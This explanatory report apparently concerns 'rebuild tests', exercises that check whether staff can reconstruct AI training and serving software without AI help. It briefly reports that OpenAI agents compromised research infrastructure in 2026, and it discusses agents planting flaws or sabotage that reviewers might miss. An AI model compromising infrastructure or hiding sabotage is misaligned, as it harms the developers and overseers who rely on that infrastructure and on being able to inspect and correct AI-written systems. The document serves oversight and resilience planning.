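# Testing whether people can rebuild an AI training and serving stack without AI help

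## What a rebuild test is and why AI developers might run one

In a rebuild test, an organisation removes part of the software that trains or runs its AI models and asks people to reconstruct it without AI help. The test measures whether engineers could still build that software themselves and how long they would need. Other fields have older tests of reconstruction, such as the Nth Country Experiment and the restart drills of power-grid operators. AI developers might run a rebuild test because AI now writes most of their new code, and some of their researchers say they have more or less stopped reading it.

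Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged, or accepted, into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI model that works through a task in steps, running programs and reading the results as it goes). The 80% figure is, if anything, low, because Anthropic's attribution misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes auto-generated code that nobody typed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects public statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which put AI's share of new code at 75% or more.

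A count of lines of code doesn't show who directed the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude "led" about 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. These ratings deserve some caution because Claude studied how staff carried out about 15,000 sampled tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of AI involvement.

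OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time was below the human total. The same page reports another change that may matter more for a rebuild test. Researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and attendance has fallen at the office hours teams held to troubleshoot colleagues' experiments. One team has stopped holding them. Engineers had used the channel and the office hours to learn from each other how the infrastructure worked. An Anthropic employee describes the same loss, calling each small favour that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

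Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI say they now read or write little code themselves. One Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague, roon, who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore", according to the news site Hvylya's summary of the interview.

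None of this shows that these people could not do the work. Five months without coding by hand does not erase ten years of experience, and people still intervene often. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. There is some evidence that dependence on AI harms skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. But this finding is about learning, so it probably applies more to engineers who joined after the agents were introduced than to those who built the systems by hand.

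### The layers of the stack

The AI training and serving stack is all the software and procedures that use data and chips to train a model and then answer users' requests with it. The bottom layer consists of the chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and their drivers, which are low-level programs that let other software control the chips. Kernels are short programs that each perform one mathematical operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, as fast as the chip permits. Compilers translate researchers' code into instructions for the chip, and many also generate kernels. A large model is too big for one chip, so communication software passes intermediate results among the thousands of chips that share the work.

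The data pipeline gathers text, images and other material, removes duplicates and low-quality material, and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes as input. The training loop feeds the model a batch of this data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output) to reduce that error, repeating the process for weeks. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant through example answers and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards the model's better attempts at a task. Evaluation tests the model's abilities and safety.

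The serving engine is the software that answers users. It loads the parameters, groups many users' requests so that they share the chips, and generates each answer token by token, a process called inference. Monitoring records errors, failing chips, slow responses and suspicious behaviour across the whole stack, and raises alerts.

Much of AI research happens outside this stack. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. When OpenAI classified its agents' output this way, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August that category had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Agents have therefore moved into building and running, which people would have to do without AI in a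 rebuild test, while people still decide what to pursue. As a result, an engineer could be excellent at the current job but badly out of practice at the work needed for the test.

People probably lose practice faster in some layers of the stack than in others. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of inference coding tasks. If those figures are typical, people who write serving engines still have to do much of that work themselves, or at least fix the agents' attempts, while people who monitor training runs have far less left to do by hand.

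### The parts of a test, and an invented example

A rebuild test is an exercise in which people reconstruct a removed part of the stack under set rules, a time limit and a scoring scheme. The organisers give the team a starting package of code, documents, data, logs, hardware and model weights (parameters). They ban AI help and state beforehand how strict the ban is. Work under this ban is called unassisted. The original component is the reference system, and the rebuilt one must match it on a list of fidelity criteria, which are measurable conditions that the organisers fix before anyone starts. The time to rebuild runs from the start until the rebuilt component meets every criterion.

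The example test, invented here to make the choices concrete, gives teams of four 30 days to rebuild a serving engine and the training loop of a one-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. By day 30, the new engine should answer requests and the new loop should train the model as the old ones did, within the tolerances in the criteria.

Whether the team may read documentation that an AI wrote, and whether one of the four can be the person who built the original, depends on why the company wants the test. It could have at least three quite different reasons.

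### Outage, distrust and oversight

A company may want to know whether it can keep operating if a technical failure, a cyberattack or a legal order makes AI unavailable. AI developers run their coding agents on their own serving engines, so if those engines fail, engineers also lose the tools they would normally use to repair them.

At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little guidance, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days, which presumably assumes engineers who are in practice. Engineers may also have to fix code they neither wrote nor asked for. At OpenAI, anyone can now have AI build systems on the shared data infrastructure, and when one breaks, the infrastructure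 team has to take it over. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," says Tang, whose team this is, in an article by the publication Every.

A test for this purpose should resemble the emergency. The team should be whoever would be on duty, and they should start with every document and backup that would survive, including any written by AI. Rebuilding quickly matters more than reproducing the original exactly, since a slower engine that answers correctly will do for a while. A thirty-day limit is too long, because hardly any company could leave its product switched off for a month. A company could also rent a rival's model in the meantime, so the total loss of AI is a narrower risk than it first appears.

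Carrying on when a company no longer trusts its AI is a different problem, because the agents still work but everything they have already made is in doubt. OpenAI faced a limited version of this problem in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training (a container is a sealed-off environment in which a program runs), then restored it with significant extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The episode is evidence that distrust of AI can suddenly disrupt a training stack. It does not show what people can do without AI, because OpenAI's account does not describe staff giving up agents while they reconfigured their work.

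Deciding what to put in the starting package is the hard part of a test for this purpose. If agents might have planted a flaw, their code, comments, documentation and tests are all suspect, and a team that copies any of them may rebuild the flaw. At Anthropic, excluding everything Claude wrote would leave less than a fifth of the lines merged as of May. The reference system is also suspect. A closer match to it is normally better, but here a perfect match could include the sabotage, so the organisers need criteria based on an independent statement of what the component should do.

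A sceptic could argue that developers will rarely distrust all AI at once, so engineers who lost one coding agent might switch to an older model or a competitor's. Something similar happened when OpenAI restricted its Astra model on August 7 because of signs of critical cyber capabilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% within a week, and increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of that drop. Switching is a reasonable alternative if the fault is peculiar to one model, but it is less reassuring if the older model wrote some of the suspect code or if similar training gave both models the same fault.

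Apart from preparing for emergencies, AI developers might run a rebuild test to check that overseers understand what they approve. People at these companies sign off on changes that AI wrote and often reviewed too. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on proposed changes to its code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes a similar system at OpenAI that covers every internal pull request (a proposed change to the code), and lists over-reliance by developers as one of its risks. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless and propose comprehension audits, in which auditors question the responsible staff. In a rebuild test, the same staff would show their understanding by rebuilding the component, on the debatable assumption that people who understand it can do so.

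The participants should then be the people who approved the component, even if the company has better systems programmers. They should get little notice so that they cannot study for the test. The documentation should be sparse, because a team can follow a good manual without understanding much. The component can be small.

One run of the example test cannot serve all of these purposes. If four of the company's strongest engineers passed in 25 days using the full AI-written documentation, that would be decent evidence that the company could recover from a very long outage. It would be weak evidence about a loss of trust, because the documentation could have introduced the same flaw into the rebuilt stack. It would be almost no evidence about the researchers who approve changes every day, since none of them took part.

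### What developers measure at present

A company would have little use for a rebuild test if measurements it already takes, or could easily take, showed whether its staff could rebuild the stack without AI help. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and how well people oversee the process. Five are experiments and two are surveys; the rest use records of daily operations and facts about the organisation, such as headcount. They share the worry behind rebuild tests, warning that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the "detailed, ground-level understanding of systems and codebases" that they need to spot errors. None of the 14 metrics directly tests for that loss.

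The measure closest to a rebuild test compares human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on the same research tasks. The human-only teams work unassisted, but the tasks come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems such as replicating published machine learning papers, and the participants need only have relevant expertise. An engineer might do well on a benchmark but struggle with the company's own training loop, or the reverse. The comparison mainly measures the gap between teams, and if that gap widens from one year to the next, the cause could just as well be better AI as a decline in the engineers' skills. Chan and colleagues caution that differences in participants' skill make human results hard to compare over time.

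Several of the other metrics would detect conditions in which skill is likely to fade. Time-tracking software could show researchers spending fewer hours on debugging and more on directing agents, which would be a useful warning, though hours don't measure ability. Headcount and seniority are even less direct measures, because an employee who has not written code for five months is counted the same as before. The proposed staff survey covers how much AI speeds up each task and how far it could replace a new junior researcher, but none of its sample questions is about whether the respondent could finish the task without AI.

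Two more metrics concern errors that go undetected. For the first, an organisation instructs an AI to sabotage research work and counts how many attempts its oversight systems catch. For the second, it counts the defects in AI-written output and measures how long they go unnoticed. Both scores depend on automated reviewers as well as human understanding, so a good enough automated reviewer could keep them good even as staff understood less and less.

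The companies' own figures also leave out staff understanding. Anthropic reports the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of its agents and the allocation of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers agent usage, researchers' time and their views on AI, lines of code changed and experiments run. Bodkin and colleagues examined both companies' earlier releases and found no metric that addresses staff understanding. They consider how often people intervene in agents' work the closest proxy, but a poor one, because someone who doesn't understand the code can still step in when the output fails.

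To turn the human-only comparison into a rebuild test, a company would have its own staff rebuild its own components instead of having recruits do benchmark tasks. Chan and colleagues rate even the benchmark version as only moderately feasible, largely because people with the right skills are expensive.

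## Which parts of the stack a test should cover

No team could carry out a test that required rebuilding the whole stack, because each layer depends on another. Nano-vLLM, an open-source serving engine of about 1,200 lines, relies on outside libraries for most of its GPU work. *Understanding LLM Inference Through Nano-vLLM* (dongwang218, 2026) reports timings for the engine as it answered 128 prompts with a four-billion-parameter model. Matrix multiplication took about 67% of the GPU's working time, and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, took another 15%. The kernels for both come from two libraries, cuBLAS and FlashAttention. Those libraries depend on a compiler and a driver, the driver works only with certain chips, and the chips come from factories that hardly any company could build.

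The organisers therefore have to say which parts of the stack they remove and which they leave in place. In the example test, they delete the serving engine and the training loop. They leave the chips, drivers, compilers, public kernel libraries, stored training data and PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks. PyTorch automatically works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, so a team that has it can write a basic training loop in a few hundred lines. Without PyTorch, the team would have to write the code for those calculations by hand, so passing the test with PyTorch in place is no evidence that the team could manage without it.

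### Four questions for each component

One criterion for including a component in the test is how much work would stop without it. Spending on computing power gives a rough first answer, but it is safer to list the jobs that would fail with the component switched off. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went on serving customers. That split could understate how much the serving engine matters compared with the training loop, because the engine also runs researchers' coding agents and generates the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

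One criterion for choosing a layer to test is how much of it AI wrote. A company-wide figure, such as Anthropic's 80%, can hide large differences between layers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Claude wrote almost 100% of the kernels when Anthropic moved a model to AMD's chips. Claude had prompt processing working in about three days, on a job that used to take up to 12 months. Anthropic's staff may never have written a kernel for those chips by hand.

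Records of code changes are the obvious source for estimating AI's share of the work, but they undercount it. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests to open-source AI projects and treat that as a minimum. Agents' success rates don't measure AI's share either, because agents could still write most of the code in tasks where a person steps in. The rates also change fast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents' success rate without human help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so last year's estimate of AI's share is probably out of date.

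A public substitute could often replace a serving engine, at least for a while. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) described one method of managing an engine's memory as an industry norm, available in several public engines. For a small training loop, there is nanochat, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes it as about 8,000 lines of code covering everything from splitting text into tokens to a chat page. Nanochat trains a model of roughly 550 million parameters, about half the size of the one in the example test, in under four hours for around $100.

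If a good substitute for the company's own engine exists, there is less reason to run a test about outages, since a team could install the substitute. The substitute is irrelevant if the test is meant to find out whether overseers understand what they approve, because they approve changes to the company's own engine. In that case, the organisers have to forbid the team to install the substitute.

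Success is much easier to measure for a rebuilt serving engine than for a rebuilt data pipeline. With a serving engine, the organisers can load the same weights into the old and new versions, send both the same prompts, and compare answers and speed within hours. With a data pipeline, two filters can keep different documents and be equally good, so the only real check is to train a model on each set.

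The table scores each layer for the example test from 0 to 3. A higher score is a stronger reason to test the layer, and a zero in any column rules it out. The company and the scores are invented, and "written by AI" means written by that company's own agents.

| Layer | Work that stops | Written by AI | Lack of a substitute | Ease of measuring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and drivers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Out |
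| Compilers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Out |
| Kernels | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Communication software | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Data pipeline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Training loop | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Post-training | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Serving engine | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The serving engine scores highest, and the training loop ties with kernels. The organisers chose the training loop over kernels because writing fast kernels could take the whole 30 days, and because they can test a single kernel separately in a short exercise.

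Adding the columns treats them as equally important, which they rarely are. A company worried about whether overseers understand AI-written code might count the "written by AI" column twice, and kernels would then tie with the serving engine at 12. A company worried about outages might instead double "work that stops" and "lack of a substitute", and post-training would then tie with the training loop at 13. The serving engine stays at or near the top either way, so it's a fairly safe choice for a first test.

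### Four starting packages

The same serving engine could take a team an afternoon or defeat it completely, depending on what the organisers hand over at the start.

The easiest package is the full source code, which the team has to get running again on empty machines. Redeploying tests operational knowledge, such as which library versions work together, which settings exist only on one server, and what order the services have to start in. It doesn't test whether anyone could write the engine. The full source code may still be the right package for a company preparing for an outage, since backups of the code would normally survive.

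A harder package replaces the code with a specification, a document that describes the component's required inputs and outputs, speed, and error handling. Reimplementing the component from this document tests the team's programming skill. It also tests whether the specification is complete, because the team will run into anything its writers left out.

*The Code of Theseus* (2026) tested how much design documents help AI agents rebuild software. The agents rebuilt 29 libraries, in some runs with requirements and architecture documents recovered from the originals. The documents made no significant difference to the share of tests the rebuilt libraries passed, and the results rule out a gain of more than six percentage points. With the documents, however, the agents divided the code into modules significantly more like the original ones. People may use such documents differently, but if the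 result carries over, an architecture document would matter most when other engineers have to maintain the rebuilt code and expect to find things in their usual places. It would be a liability when the company distrusts the original design, because it would lead engineers to reproduce more of that design.

Reconstructing a component from papers and logs is harder still. The team might receive published articles, internal write-ups and the record of a past training run, including the error at each step. The engineers know roughly what the system did and must infer the rest, for instance by adjusting the size of the parameter updates until their error curve follows the old one. This tests research judgement as well as programming. A company that had lost both its code and the people who wrote it would face a similar task.

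The hardest package gives the team only a goal, such as "answer 500 requests a minute with these weights on these chips". It tests whether the team can design a system. The design may well differ from the original, so the fidelity criteria must be about what the system does, not how it is built. Even with this package, experienced engineers will remember published methods and can use them.

A running copy of the original makes any of the harder packages easier. In the benchmark *ProgramDistill* (2026), AI agents rebuilt twelve web applications from a bare scaffold, a description of what each product could do, and a live version they could try. Human engineers could settle most gaps in a specification by experimenting with a live version. There would be no live version in an outage, so a test of readiness for an outage should switch it off. The organisers' definition of unassisted work determines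 whether the documents in a package may be AI-written.

The example test uses a specification, the model's weights, and logs of past requests and training runs. The organisers withhold the source code and switch off the old system.

### Inside a serving engine

The engine's request scheduler decides when to process each request. In nano-vLLM, as dongwang218 explains, the scheduler keeps one queue of requests waiting to start and another of requests in progress. A new request first goes through prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, and then decode, in which the model generates the answer one token at a time. If GPU memory runs short, the scheduler discards the stored work of the request it added most recently and puts that request back in the waiting queue.

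Batching, or processing requests together, saves the most time in decode, where the GPU spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. One read can serve a hundred requests in almost the same time as one. *LLMRunner* (2026) describes how early engines waited for a whole batch to finish before admitting new requests, so the slot used by a ten-word reply sat empty until a two-thousand-word reply in the same batch was done. Continuous batching, introduced by a system called Orca, lets the scheduler give that slot to a new request at the next token.

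The key-value cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so the model doesn't have to recompute them each time it adds a token. It takes up a lot of memory. In a standard model, each token takes up 2 × layers × width × bytes per number, in bytes. The 2 stands for a key and a value, and the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. *vToken* (2026) works this out for a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.8 megabytes per token, or more than 25 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,000 tokens.

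Even with a small model, the team would still have to write a proper cache manager. If the one-billion-parameter model in the example test had 16 layers and a width of 2,048, each token would take about 0.13 megabytes of cache. A hundred users with 4,000 tokens each would need 52 gigabytes, about 26 times as much as the model's own weights.

The usual design is PagedAttention, which the developers of the public engine vLLM introduced in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023). The engine divides each request's cache into blocks that hold a fixed number of tokens and can sit anywhere in memory. A block table records where each block is. The engine allocates blocks as an answer grows, so it doesn't have to reserve space for the longest possible answer.

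In each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler finishes the step by turning those scores into probabilities and drawing one token. Many samplers first discard all but the k highest-scoring tokens, which is called top-k sampling. Sampling took only 3% of GPU time in dongwang218's profile, but an error there can spoil an answer even if everything else works.

In nano-vLLM, the scheduler is about 85 lines of code and the cache manager about 153. The core of the engine is roughly 500 lines, and its speed is comparable to vLLM's. Two people could read all of it in a day.

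It is small partly because it leaves out most of what a company needs to serve customers. It has no web server, and it returns nothing until every prompt in a batch is finished, so users can't watch an answer appear or cancel it. It runs on one machine, supports one family of models, and cannot use quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory.

LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025) describes a small engine that handles live requests. It has 5,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 300,000 in SGLang, the same group's full engine. When LMSYS replayed 1,000 real requests to a 32-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, the two engines performed almost identically. The published commands for that comparison turn off SGLang's system for reusing cached work between requests, so the result covers only the basic serving path. Mini-SGLang also uses existing attention kernels instead of implementing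 its own.

Line counts like these are weak evidence about difficulty, because the developers of Mini-SGLang could refer to SGLang and had no deadline. The small engines are more useful for setting a test's scope, because their lists of omissions show which features the organisers have to mention. The example test's specification requires live requests, streaming of partial answers and cancellation on a single machine. It leaves out quantisation and work across several machines.

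Real code doesn't always divide into the components shown in a textbook diagram. vLLM's walk-through of its engine describes an object called the model runner, which holds the sampler, the cache and the working memory for each pass through the model. To remove only the sampler, organisers would have to split that object and specify everything that passes between the sampler and the rest. It may be easier to remove the whole object.

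### Joints between components

Components can pass their own tests and still fail together. According to InfoQ (2025), three overlapping infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of conversation, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. A wrong setting on another group of servers corrupted token generation. A latent compiler bug broke the top-k step for almost two weeks.

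A team could have rebuilt the sampler perfectly, tested it on ordinary GPUs and never seen the compiler bug, which arose on Google's TPU chips. The faults also made one another harder to diagnose, since each produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic was still adding affected models to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September and declared the incident resolved on 17 September.

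Components inside the engine also depend on each other. *vAttention* (2024) explains that the cache manager has to pass its block tables to the attention kernel while the engine runs. The block size also has to suit the kernel. The paper found that vLLM's decode kernel at the time became much slower with blocks of 64 or 128 tokens, while Nano-vLLM uses blocks of 256 with a different kernel. An engineer who rebuilt only the cache manager could choose a sensible block size, pass every memory allocation test, and still slow the whole engine down.

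Some connections between parts of the stack have no written description. LMSYS warns that new code in a large engine can easily break "implicit invariants", which are unwritten conditions that the rest of the program relies on. A specification will tend to omit these conditions because its writers don't know about them or think they are too obvious to mention.

Organisers can test how well the parts of the stack work together by scoring chains of behaviours as well as single ones. *ProgramDistill* has 590 tests of single behaviours and 413 of workflows in which several behaviours depend on one another. A chained test for a serving engine might start a long answer, force the scheduler to evict it, resume it, and check that the final text is correct.

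The example test has another interface, between the training loop and the serving engine. The organisers can serve the old model's weights with the new engine, serve weights from the new loop with the old engine (which they switch back on for scoring), and then run both new components together. If the new components share a token numbering that differs from the original, they would work together, but both mixed pairs would produce nonsense. That might be acceptable after a total loss, but not if the company still wants to serve the models it trained before.

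### Choosing components at random

The four questions identify the components that matter most. But testing only those components would not show how common failure is across the stack, and staff who can guess which components will be tested may study those and neglect the rest. Choosing some components at random addresses both problems. The ten layers in the table are too coarse to sample from, so the organisers would first list smaller pieces, such as the scheduler, each kernel and each data filter, and list the joints separately.

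Suppose a share f of the items would fail a rebuild test. One random test then passes with probability 1 − f, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. To make that chance at least p, the organisers need

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f),

rounded up to a whole number. If 10% of items would fail and the company wants a 90% chance of finding one, n is 21.9, so it needs 22 tests.

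Bodkin and colleagues give a table of the same calculation for their comprehension audits:

| Share that would fail | Tests for a 50% chance of detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They consider 17 audits in three months a modest number, which is reasonable when each audit is mainly a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. A rebuild test takes far longer. Running the example test 22 times would take 2,640 person-days, so a company might manage three runs. If a quarter of the items would fail, three tests of randomly chosen items would find a failure only 58% of the time. Even if half would fail, all three tests would pass one time in eight. Random selection is therefore practical mainly for small items that a team can rebuild in a day or two.

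The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful here. If the only person who understood GPU memory has left, the cache manager, several kernels and the connections between them may all fail for the same reason, and a draw can miss such a cluster more easily than the table implies. A short list requires fewer tests, because the organisers never draw the same item twice. If it has only 40 items and four would fail, 17 tests give a 90% chance of drawing at least one of them. The formula also assumes that a test always exposes a weak item, but an unusually strong team might pass anyway. If tests exposed only 80% of weak items, the organisers would need 28 tests instead of 22.

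When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues recommend using warning signs to choose what to audit, while still drawing some audits at random, either across the organisation or within each part of it, so that the company can follow the trend. One warning sign is a lack of human review. In their open-source sample, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. For accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, the share was below 30%. A company could first test components built mainly from unreviewed changes, as long as it keeps those results separate from the random ones, because components chosen for looking weak would overstate the failure rate of the whole stack.

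## What counts as working without AI

Organisers who ban "AI help" have to say which kinds they mean, because engineers get it from more than chatbots. An editor may complete a line of code with a language model, a search engine may put an AI-written answer above its results, and an AI agent may have written the manual an engineer consults. Existing bans differ in what they cover. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* requires applicants to complete take-home tests without Claude unless the company tells them otherwise. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, developers working without AI had to turn off code completion that used a language model but could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI internally.

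The table gives four levels of strictness. Each level also includes the bans in the rows above it.

| Level | What it bans | Purpose it suits | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant ban | Chat assistants and coding agents | An outage of the company's own models | Low |
| Suggestion ban | AI code completion and AI search summaries | A total loss of AI, or a check on engineers' own skill | Low to moderate, since many ordinary products now include these features |
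| Document ban | AI-written manuals, specifications and code comments | Distrust of what AI has written, or a check on overseers' understanding | High if the real emergency would leave the documents intact |
| Tool ban | AI-written tools, compilers and libraries | Distrust of everything AI has made | Very high, because engineers lose ordinary equipment |

The assistant ban is easy to explain, but a test under it measures skill poorly because it still allows completion tools, which can write a whole function from its name. The suggestion ban rules out these tools too, but it takes more preparation because organisers have to check every editor, search engine and bug tracker for AI features.

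Banning AI assistants and suggestions makes a rebuild test more realistic, because the test is about the days when engineers don't have AI. In hiring, realism can be a good reason to allow AI. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test for performance engineers at Anthropic, which more than 1,000 applicants completed and in which they could use AI. When Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within the two-hour limit, some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume instead replaced the test with deliberately strange puzzles, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because applicants would have AI on the job.

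The document ban is harder to justify on those grounds, because people who give up AI probably depend more on documents. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*) asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 programming activities and experiences with and without AI. Respondents said that with AI they talked less with peers about technical problems, searched documentation less and used a debugger less, but they reported only small differences in writing and fixing code. The differences were larger among people with at least five years' experience. These are self-reports from a small group of volunteers, but they suggest that engineers who lose AI will turn to colleagues and documentation. If AI wrote most of the recent documentation, the ban leaves the team with older documents, which may describe a version of the system that no longer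 exists.

### When AI wrote the tools

The tool ban is hard to apply when AI wrote software that engineers treat as basic equipment. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from NVIDIA. VibeTensor is a deep learning runtime, the software that stores a model's numbers, runs operations on them, manages the GPU's memory and calculates how each parameter should change. Most researchers use PyTorch for this.

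Coding agents produced VibeTensor in about two months. People gave them requirements and priorities but did not review individual changes or run the checks. The agents compiled the code, ran tests, compared results with PyTorch's, and kept the changes that passed. The release has about 200,000 lines, roughly a quarter of them tests. To see whether the parts worked together, Xu and colleagues trained three small models, including a miniature language model on Shakespeare, and the error fell much as it did with PyTorch. Training took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as with PyTorch, and Xu and colleagues caution against using VibeTensor in production. Agents have improved a good deal since January 2026, so they could plausibly build a runtime that a company would adopt.

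Suppose the company in the example test had built its training loop on such a runtime. If the organisers remove the runtime, the team has to write its own code for gradients and GPU memory first, and running out of time would show very little about whether the team could write a training loop. If the organisers leave it in place, a pass would partly reflect the work of agents, which have already done much of the hard work.

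Leaving it in place could also make the test harder. During VibeTensor's development, one training run went wrong only after many steps because the code reused GPU memory that it had not cleared. The agents fixed that bug, but a similar one could delay a rebuild team by days, since it would look like a mistake in the team's new loop. Xu and colleagues also describe a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that each work correctly combine into a slow system. In VibeTensor, one safety lock can force independent gradient calculations to wait for each other, so a team might miss its speed target because of a lock that no person had reviewed.

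The organisers could replace the runtime with PyTorch, but that wouldn't fully remove AI's work either. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in open-source AI projects, so current releases of many standard libraries probably contain some AI-written code. VibeTensor in turn depends on existing software, since it needs NVIDIA's compiler tools and its agents used PyTorch as their reference.

Engineers who worry that a compiler has been sabotaged can use bootstrappable builds, which rebuild the compiler in stages from a small base that people can inspect. That is a lot of work for a test of a serving engine. Most organisers would do better to allow a fixed list of older tools, provided they can find out which versions people wrote without AI.

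### Establishing who wrote what

A check for AI use can start with version control, which stores every accepted change, or commit, with an author and a date. Claude Code normally adds a line to its commits naming Claude as co-author. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used that line to collect almost 7.8 million commits by about 185,000 people over 13 months. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used three further signs: the account that made the change, the author's name and the author's email address.

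These signs identify a lot of AI-written code, but code without them may also be AI-written. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), agents often commit through the developer's own command line and may or may not mark their work. Users can change Claude Code's attribution line to any text. Bodkin and colleagues add that OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves no trackable mark by default, and that squash merging, which combines several commits into one, erases existing marks.

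Software can't reliably identify agents' commits when their signatures are missing. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, hid the signatures on agents' commits from 1,226 repositories and trained detectors to tell them from human ones. Given one commit of each kind, the detectors rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's up to 86% of the time. But because only about 6% of the commits in the sample were by agents, at most a third of the commits a detector flagged were known to be theirs. The true share could be a little higher, because some commits counted as human may be unsigned AI work. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, and much less on the code, so a developer who wrote short messages for an agent's commits would remove much of the evidence.

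Horikawa and colleagues also describe a dispute that can't be resolved from the records. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a change that added 8,770 lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. In a rebuild test, the change would breach only the suggestion ban if the contributor is right, but also the assistant ban if the maintainer is right.

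A person's name on a commit is weak evidence too. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that authorship used to imply some understanding because somebody had to write the code, but now the named author may have merged an agent's module after a careful review, a skim or no review at all. Wheeler concludes that no reweighting of commit records can show who understands the code. That may be too strong for teams that enforce careful review, but organisers still can't assume that the named author wrote the code.

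Dates are useful only when somebody other than the author can vouch for them. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code build a repository with fake commit dates so that readers could browse the history of Anthropic's published prompts. The purpose was harmless, but anyone can backdate a commit. A backup that an outside firm has held since 2024 is much better evidence than a repository whose history begins in 2024. Companies can also lose records when they change systems. After its number of merges per day grew more than tenfold, Anthropic moved to an in-house version control system in five months. A migration like that preserves provenance only if engineers carry over the authors, dates and messages as well as the code.

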